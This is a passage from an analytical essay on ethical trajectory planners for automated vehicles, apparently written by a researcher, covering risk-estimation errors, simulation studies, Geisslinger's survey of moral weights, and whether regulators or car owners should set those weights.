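The quality of the training also seems to have mattered more than the moral terms. Li and Okhrin tested three simpler programs, each without one part of the full design, which gives seven comparisons between ethical and selfish versions. In five, the ethical version put other people at more risk than the selfish one. Li and Okhrin attribute this to ineffective learning. Even with the right terms in its cost function, a program may not learn to minimise them.

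In one test scenario, the car is behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy traffic coming the other way. The standard version tried to overtake through a narrow gap, while the full ethical version stayed behind. Most people would want the car to stay behind, but J_B, J_E and J_M would probably all favour that too, so the scenario doesn't show how the program handles a conflict between them. Li and Okhrin also didn't train versions with only one of the terms.

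Their risk estimate is also unsuited to questions about lane position. It counts a collision as possible only if the car's planned path and the other party's most likely path overlap. If a cyclist was expected to ride straight on, a car could pass 20 centimetres away and the estimated risk would still be zero. In the example of the truck and the cyclist, this method would probably give every trajectory a risk of zero.

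### Whose estimate of the risk?

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner's single collision probability leaves out the other party's view. Their planner estimates two risks for each possible collision, one based on the ego vehicle's uncertainty about the other party and one based on the other party's likely uncertainty about the ego vehicle.

This can change a ranking. Suppose the car estimates that overtaking through a driver's blind spot has a collision probability of 0.001, with a harm of 0.5 to each party. Staying behind has a probability of 0.002 and the same harm. The average risk is 0.0005 for overtaking and 0.001 for staying behind, so J_B selects overtaking. But suppose the other driver, who knows less, would estimate the collision probability of overtaking at 0.01. Using that estimate for the other driver raises their risk to 0.005 and the average for overtaking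 to 0.00275, so J_B selects staying behind. J_E, which previously rated the two options equally, now also selects staying behind.

Tolksdorf and colleagues compared their three planners in 683 scenarios, also from CommonRoad. Of these, 547 were at T-junctions, 71 were at lane merges and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. The egoistic planner used only the ego vehicle's perspective, the altruistic planner used only the other road users' perspectives, and the collective planner used the average of the two. Because no good model exists for what other people expect an automated car to do, the researchers set the other road users' uncertainty by hand at three levels and ran the altruistic and collective planners at each.

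The collective planner lowered the estimated risk to others by up to 22.3% while increasing its own by a smaller amount. The altruistic planner's results show why a car shouldn't ignore its own occupants. It put them at much greater risk without consistently doing much better for other people than the collective planner.

The planners behaved differently in understandable ways. In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic planner went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two waited. In one merging scenario, the collective planner took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well and waited for a wider one when they couldn't. Considering other people's view doesn't always slow the car down, since the collective planner travelled slightly further than the egoistic one in the merging scenarios when the other drivers' uncertainty was low.

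It is less clear that these results show a reduction in danger. A collision between two vehicles involves both, so the two probabilities are estimates of the same event, and a planner should normally use the better-informed one. If the other driver's ignorance makes them more likely to move into the car's path, it raises the real probability of a collision for both parties, so the car's own forecast should account for it.

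That couldn't happen in these simulations because the other vehicles didn't react to the ego vehicle, so what their drivers supposedly knew had no effect on where they went. The reduction of up to 22.3% is therefore in an estimate that the planner was designed to lower, under uncertainty levels that the researchers chose. Tolksdorf and colleagues evaluated the planners by risk cost, distances and progress, and didn't count collisions or injuries.

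The other driver's view still matters morally, because people can reasonably object to a manoeuvre that frightens them or takes away their chance to protect themselves, even if the car has judged it correctly. But this objection is different from a complaint about a likely serious injury, so a separate term for surprising people would probably represent it better than a higher collision probability.

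The comparison also doesn't test the conflict between J_B, J_E and J_M, because the collective planner minimises something close to total risk and neither alternative has a term for equality or for the greatest harm. The comparison supports impartiality, which all three principles share.

### How estimation errors change the ranking

Some principles are much more sensitive than others to errors in the risk estimates. Suppose the planner has misjudged the cyclist's risk in the example with the truck by the same factor on all three trajectories. J_B keeps selecting trajectory 1 unless the true risk is more than seven times the estimate. J_E switches from trajectory 3 to trajectory 2 if the true risk is 18% lower than the estimate. J_E depends on the gaps between risks, and a small error in one of two similar risks can greatly change the gap.

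Errors in the collision probability don't affect J_M, but the harm exponent magnifies errors in the harm estimate. With an exponent of 40, overestimating the greatest harm by 5% makes J_M about seven times too large.

Even an error that affects everyone equally can change which trajectory has the lowest weighted sum. If every collision probability is too low by the same factor, J_B and J_E are too low by that factor, while J_M stays the same. With the survey's weights and an exponent of 40, the planner selects trajectory 3 using the estimated probabilities. Using the true probabilities, it would select trajectory 1 if they were more than 3.8 times the estimates, or trajectory 2 if they were less than about 0.28 times the estimates.

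Errors of this size are quite possible. Suppose a cyclist will hit the car only if they end up at least 1.5 metres to the left of the forecast position. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.75 metres, the chance of this is about 2.3%. If the software is overconfident and uses 0.5 metres, it will estimate the chance at 0.13%, 17 times lower.

Tolksdorf and colleagues found that WaleNet, the Munich group's own prediction network, often gave physically impossible forecasts that were overconfident, particularly for the first moments. They replaced any forecast that exceeded an acceleration limit with one from a simple model in which the vehicle keeps its speed and rate of turn. Geisslinger's dissertation mentions another source of underestimation. The network's bell-shaped distributions extend beyond the road, so some of the probability falls where a vehicle couldn't drive, leaving too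 little for where it could.

Overestimating risk can bias a planner that compares risks to different people, though engineers often prefer it because it seems the safer mistake. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf and colleagues note that some planners represent each road user as a single circle, which makes the calculation much easier but less accurate. A circle around a truck 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide extends almost five metres beyond each side of the truck, while a circle around a cyclist extends well under a metre. The planner would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger from the truck and move towards the cyclist. Covering the truck with five overlapping circles, in line with the method they recommend, would reduce the excess to about half a metre.

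Perception software may also detect some groups of people less reliably than others. If it misses a pedestrian, none of the cost function's terms include that person's risk, even if the function is designed to treat everyone equally. Geisslinger acknowledges this problem but leaves it to the developers of the perception software.

Better forecasts could therefore improve a planner more than better weights would. In *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, Wei and Wang (2023) gave the Munich planner a revised prediction network and an additional term for total risk, then ran the old and new versions in 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios. The new version completed 78.0% of the scenarios, up from 70.7%, and total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16. But harm to vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45.

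Wei and Wang think the weight on the additional term may have caused that rise. This would fit the usual worry about minimising total risk, but they changed the forecasts and the cost function together, so their results cannot separate the two effects. The rise is also small enough to be chance. The gap between the unmodified planner's total of 22.35 and the 15.21 in Geisslinger's run with the survey's weights is more informative. Differences in settings or choice of scenarios seem to have mattered far more than whether the planner was ethical or selfish.

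### Traffic that reacts

In the CommonRoad simulations, the vehicle behind follows a fixed track, so it may hit the car when the car slows down, whereas a real driver would brake. This makes caution look more dangerous than it is. When Geisslinger tightened the ceiling on acceptable risk from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, total harm rose from 12.00 to 12.73. Geisslinger's explanation is that slowing down or stopping can cause accidents when nobody else reacts. The average speed was slightly higher under the strictest ceiling (8.75 m/s) than under one of 10⁻³ (8.68 m/s).

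This affects the comparison between the principles, because they lead to different amounts of braking. J_M mostly rewards lower speeds, so it may do better in traffic that reacts to the car. Fixed tracks can also hide the drawbacks of caution, since simulated pedestrians never learn to take advantage of a car that always stops.

Researchers already have tools for more realistic tests. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026), a planner called FrenetiX drives the simulated vehicles in CommonRoad scenarios and keeps replanning to avoid collisions. FrenetiX chooses trajectories with a cost function that the user can define, so researchers could give every vehicle the same cost function (J_B, J_E or J_M) and see what happens when they meet. For example, two cars that each accept more risk for the other's benefit might both hesitate at a junction.

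Road tests would remove the problem of artificial traffic, but they are at an early stage. When TUM (2023) announced the Munich planner, it described an algorithm that chooses ethically among thousands of possible behaviours in a fraction of a second. A year later, the dissertation still listed as future work putting the ethical functions on the university's research vehicle, a converted Volkswagen with a safety driver. Engineers have tested, on a real vehicle, a system that steers around pedestrians by choosing the manoeuvre with the lowest estimated risk. This helps to show that a car can act on such estimates in time, but it doesn't settle how a car should divide risk among several people.

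A test fleet would have very few collisions, so much of the useful evidence would have to come from ordinary driving. Researchers could measure how much room each planner leaves for cyclists and how fast it passes pedestrians. They could also check the forecasts by recording how often a cyclist ends up somewhere the software had given a 1% chance. If that happens 5% of the time, the estimates are wrong by a factor of five, which would be enough to change the selected trajectory in the truck example.

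## Who should set the weights, and what surveys can tell them

A planner that combines the three principles needs values for w_B, w_E and w_M, which better engineering can't determine. Geisslinger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the values should come from a social consensus among all road users. Geisslinger then ran an online survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, to find out what people would choose.

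### Nine choices between two options

Each question in the survey describes two options that affect two people. For each person, participants see a collision probability and a harm, from 0 for no injury to 1 for the greatest possible injury. They pick the option that better fits their moral views. Participants are not in the situation themselves, an arrangement based on Rawls's veil of ignorance.

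The table shows the first question, with the value of each term underneath.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 80% chance of harm 0.6 | 70% chance of harm 0.4 |
| Person 2 | Safe | 20% chance of harm 1.0 |
| Average risk (J_B) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gap in risk (J_E) | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Greatest harm (J_M) | 0.6 | 1.0 |

J_B is tied, J_E favours option B and J_M favours option A. If participants think in terms of these three principles, anyone who picks A must have weights that make A cheaper:

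$$0.24\,w_B+0.48\,w_E+0.6\,w_M<0.24\,w_B+0.08\,w_E+1.0\,w_M$$

This simplifies to w_E < w_M. Picking B implies the reverse.

The other eight answers work the same way. Because the weights add up to 1, three of the nine questions reduce to which of two weights is larger, three to whether a weight is above one sixth, and three to whether a weight is above one half. Each answer rules out some possible weights, and Geisslinger takes the centre of the remaining range. If no weights fit all nine answers, Geisslinger uses the set that comes closest.

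This is a neat way to turn moral opinions into a formula, but it is coarse. The nine questions divide the possible weights into only 30 ranges, and everyone within a range gets the weights at its centre. A participant who always chose the lowest total risk would therefore get a w_B of about 83%. Someone who cared about both J_B and J_M but not at all about J_E would still get 6% or 7% for equality.

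### What the participants chose

Geisslinger advertised the survey on LinkedIn and in the 2023 paper, and 273 people took part. The analysis excluded 26 who answered at least one question in under two seconds, on the assumption that they were clicking at random. Among the remaining 247, the average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equality.

A two-second cutoff is lenient for a question with eight numbers in it, so some careless answers probably remain. The sample is a bigger problem, because about 80% of participants were men, most were in their twenties, and Germans heavily outnumbered everyone else. Geisslinger found no clear differences by age or gender, but some groups were too small for a reliable comparison. The dissertation rightly presents the survey mainly as a demonstration of the method.

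Participants also disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. Individual values of w_M were spread over about 85 percentage points and those of w_E over about 35. Opinions differed most on a question that sets J_B against J_M. In option A, one person is certain to suffer a harm of 0.6 and the other a harm of 0.4. In option B, one person has a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0 and the other is safe. Option B has a fifth of the total risk, but many participants preferred A.

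Participants agreed much more on a question about levelling down, although they may not have recognised it as one. Option A gives the two people risks of 0.48 and 0.50, while option B gives them 0.03 and 0.35. Both people are safer under B, and only someone with a w_E above one half should choose A. Most participants chose B, so at least this part of the public seems to share the philosophers' dislike of making everyone worse off for the sake of equality.

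### An average that nobody holds

Averaging the weights can also produce a planner that most people disagree with. Suppose two people each give weights of 0.40 to J_B, 0.10 to J_E and 0.50 to J_M, and a third gives 0.83, 0.06 and 0.11. The averages are about 0.54, 0.09 and 0.37, which is close to the survey's result. In the question with the two certain injuries, the first two people would choose option A, because their w_M is larger than their w_B. A planner using the averages would choose B, because the third person's strong view outweighs the moderate views of the other two.

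Geisslinger concedes that the mean is a compromise rather than a consensus, and suggests asking people in future which settings they could accept instead of which they prefer. That seems a better question, because someone who would choose a w_B of 80% might be content with 60%, and the present survey can't show that.

### What the good fit means

For 80.6% of participants, some set of weights fitted all nine answers. Geisslinger puts the chance of this at about 7% for someone answering at random, and treats the result as a sign that the three principles represent most people's moral views. Only 30 of the 512 possible combinations of answers fit some set of weights exactly, which gives a similar chance of about 6%.

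The result shows that most participants answered thoughtfully. It is much weaker evidence for the three principles, because people who followed quite different rules would also fit perfectly. The next table lists three of these rules and the weights the method would assign to a participant who consistently followed each one.

| Rule the participant follows | w_B | w_E | w_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the greatest individual risk | 63% | 30% | 7% |
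| Minimise the sum of squared risks | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| Minimise total expected harm, after cubing each harm | 47% | 11% | 42% |
| Actual participants, on average | 53.5% | 11.7% | 34.7% |

The rule with the cubed harms is the most interesting of these because its weights are quite close to the survey's average. Cubing makes a harm of 1 count eight times as much as a harm of 0.5, which is a reasonable view if 1 means death and 0.5 means an injury that heals. People who hold this view care only about the total, but the method would assign them a 42% weight on the worst-off.

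So the 34.7% may largely reflect how much worse people think death is than a moderate injury. Future surveys could check this by asking participants how many injuries scored 0.5 are as bad as one scored 1.0. Without such a question, researchers can't tell whether people want priority for the worst-off or just a different harm scale.

The planner uses yet another scale, on which H is the chance of a serious injury. A participant who was told that 1 means the greatest possible injury was judging severity rather than that chance.

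### Do the weights carry over to the planner?

The survey's questions also use a different cost function from the simulations. The questions leave the greatest harm unchanged, which is equivalent to a harm exponent (γ) of 1. The simulations used the survey's weights, rounded to 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35, with an exponent chosen to shrink J_M. Neither the 2023 paper nor the instructions for *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, the public code from the group (TUMFTM), gives the exponent's value.

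With the average weights and a γ of 1, the cost function assigns a lower cost to the 20% chance of the greatest harm than to the two certain injuries. Above a γ of about 1.9, the order reverses. The simulations almost certainly used a much larger exponent, because at 1.9 even a mild greatest harm of 0.2 gives a J_M of about 0.047, more than a thousand times the average risk to the ego vehicle in those simulations. The planner therefore took its weights from the participants but would reject the option those weights imply.

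Setting the planner's γ to 1 would not fix this, because weights that match people's choices at the survey's high probabilities can give the opposite choices at the much lower ones in traffic. Suppose we divide every probability in the question by 1,000, so that the certain injuries become 0.1% chances and the 20% chance becomes 0.02%. Someone who chose B because its total risk was a fifth as large would presumably choose it again, since that ratio hasn't changed. But J_B is now a thousandth of what it was and J_M is unchanged, so the weighted sum selects A, whatever the exponent.

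A new survey could avoid both problems by using the planner's actual cost function and realistic probabilities. But few people have a clear intuition about the difference between a risk of 0.00003 and one of 0.00005.

### Other evidence on what people want

Earlier research mostly asked about deaths that were certain to happen. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that Americans approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, and wanted others to buy them, but for themselves they preferred cars that protected the passengers. They were also less willing to buy an automated car if the government required it to minimise deaths.

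The Moral Machine, an online game that Awad and colleagues reported on in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions from around the world. According to Paulo and co-authors, each round had 13 randomly selected dilemmas in which a car would kill one of two individuals or groups. The researchers used the choices to estimate preferences in nine categories, such as saving people over pets, passengers over pedestrians, or the law-abiding over jaywalkers. Players strongly preferred to save more lives and to save the young over the old, though Germany's ethics commission had already told programmers to ignore the preference for the young.

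Geisslinger and colleagues cite a virtual reality experiment by Faulhaber and colleagues (2019) as evidence that most road users favour minimising total risk. Participants driving a simulated car mostly steered to hit fewer people. This is good evidence that people care how many are hit, but not that they prefer J_B to other principles. When every collision means certain death, Leben's leximin procedure also saves the larger group, and so does minimising the sum of squared risks. The principles can favour different choices when probabilities and injuries vary, but they don't vary in these dilemmas.

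A survey published in 2024 came much closer to ordinary driving. Researchers showed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users and asked them to choose its position in the lane. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and it was least likely if the car stayed in the middle. Participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. They did this just as much when they imagined sitting in the self-driving car, even though leaving the middle raised their own risk. In a follow-up, 92% correctly identified the middle as the safest place for themselves.

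This is encouraging for anyone worried about the social dilemma. People may be more generous when asked to accept a slightly higher risk than when asked to accept certain death. However, they may feel differently when they are paying for a car than when they are only imagining the risk.

No set of weights in the Munich cost function can reproduce this result. The planner counts a car with five people as one road user, so J_B and J_E are both lowest in the middle. J_M is the same everywhere because every collision is fatal. The planner would therefore stay in the middle. Making it count people, as the participants wanted, would require changing the formula.

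They gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. It could not reflect the cyclist's greater vulnerability, because the collision would be fatal either way.

More recent work has tried to turn preferences directly into software settings. In 2025, researchers used a choice experiment to estimate weights for an "ethical goal function". The weights were stable across different parts of the data, so the average seems well measured. But the resulting model correctly predicted only 63.8% of participants' choices, a reminder that precise averages can coexist with wide disagreement.

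Answers can also depend on whose perspective people take. In an online survey about how heavily to penalize errors by a car's pedestrian-detection software, people who took the passenger's perspective answered differently from those who took that of someone outside the car. A regulator who surveyed only car buyers would probably get weights that pedestrians would reject.

### One setting for everyone

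If nobody else sets the weights, manufacturers will. Their customers want protection, so the planner will probably favour its own passengers.

Gogoll and Müller (2017) argue in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* that the law should prescribe one setting for every car, because free choice creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone does worse when all of them do.

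The harm totals from Geisslinger's simulations happen to have this structure. If an owner is exposed to both the harm inside their own car and the harm that other people's cars cause, their total is 9.48 + 5.73 = 15.21 when everyone uses the ethical planner. If only this owner switches to the selfish planner, it falls to 8.97 + 5.73 = 14.70. If everyone switches, it rises to 8.97 + 6.57 = 15.54. The differences are too small to show that real traffic works like this, but they illustrate why an owner might vote for a law requiring the ethical planner and still use the selfish one if they could.

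The prisoner's dilemma argument works well against selfish settings, but it is less useful for choosing between J_B, J_M and J_E, because none of these favours the owner. It also treats everyone as an owner. A child who walks to school has no setting to choose and gains nothing from other people's freedom to choose theirs. This is a further reason for a common rule, separate from the prisoner's dilemma.

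### A setting for each owner

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed instead, in *The Ethical Knob* (2017), that passengers set a control somewhere between complete altruism and complete egoism, with impartiality in the middle. Passengers would then make the choice and bear some of the responsibility for it, much as human drivers do today.

Letting passengers choose the weights respects their differing values, and the spread in the survey suggests that those values differ. The European Commission's expert group also recommended more user choice, and Geisslinger imagines manufacturers offering different ethical settings. But many of the people at risk are outside the car and have no say in the setting. Letting a passenger decide how much a cyclist's safety counts is very different from letting a patient decide on their own operation.

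The EU's 2022 rules already exclude the selfish half of the range, because they forbid a fully automated vehicle from giving the protection of people outside it lower priority than that of people inside. An owner could still choose an altruistic setting, but this choice also needs some limit because it could put other passengers, such as the owner's children, at greater risk.

Choosing between w_B, w_E and w_M is less objectionable than choosing how selfish to be, because all three terms are impartial. But a cyclist would still face different risks from two otherwise identical cars if their owners had chosen different weights, and could not tell which car was which. Geisslinger and colleagues call for both user choice and a consensus among all road users, which seem compatible only if the consensus sets the limits within which users may choose.

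### What opinion can and cannot decide

Some critics think surveys are the wrong way to answer ethical questions. In Futurium's *Researchers want to use this tool to learn how machine intelligence can make moral decisions*, the head of the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis in Karlsruhe warns that surveys show what people think is right but can't establish that they are correct. Iyad Rahwan, one of the Moral Machine's creators, agrees that a survey can't resolve ethical questions, but says policy-makers should at least know how ordinary people feel about them.

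Both points are correct, and they are compatible with the view Paulo and Kirchmair defend in their 2025 book, to which Hölzer responded, that regulators should draw on public opinion and moral theory together. In setting the weights, regulators could use moral argument to exclude some settings, such as those that reward levelling down, and to reject popular preferences that discriminate by age. Where good arguments remain on both sides, as they do between total risk and priority for the worst-off, public opinion is a fairer way to decide than an engineer's guess.

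This division isn't always clear. Theorists disagree about which settings are indefensible, and a regulator could dismiss any inconvenient survey result as prejudice. Publishing the reasons for each exclusion would help.

Anyone who sets the weights with a technical formula is still making an ethical choice. One recent trajectory planner weights four ethical principles partly by a statistical measure of how much each term varies. Such a measure can help put the terms on a common scale, but a principle isn't morally more important because its values vary more.

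Regulators may not want to prescribe weights. The same three weights lead to different driving if the exponent, harm scale or way of counting people changes, and Geisslinger doubts that anyone could oblige companies to use one particular algorithm. The dissertation suggests that companies could instead disclose how their software meets ethical requirements, or that regulators could test how cars behave in a fixed set of scenarios. Disclosure works poorly when the planner is a neural network that nobody can interpret, whereas a test needs no access to the software.

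Tests would also make it easier to ask the public a sensible question. In Geisslinger's simulations, replacing J_B with J_E slightly reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists but raised the risk to everyone else by much more. Most people could form an opinion on whether that trade-off is acceptable without knowing what w_E is.
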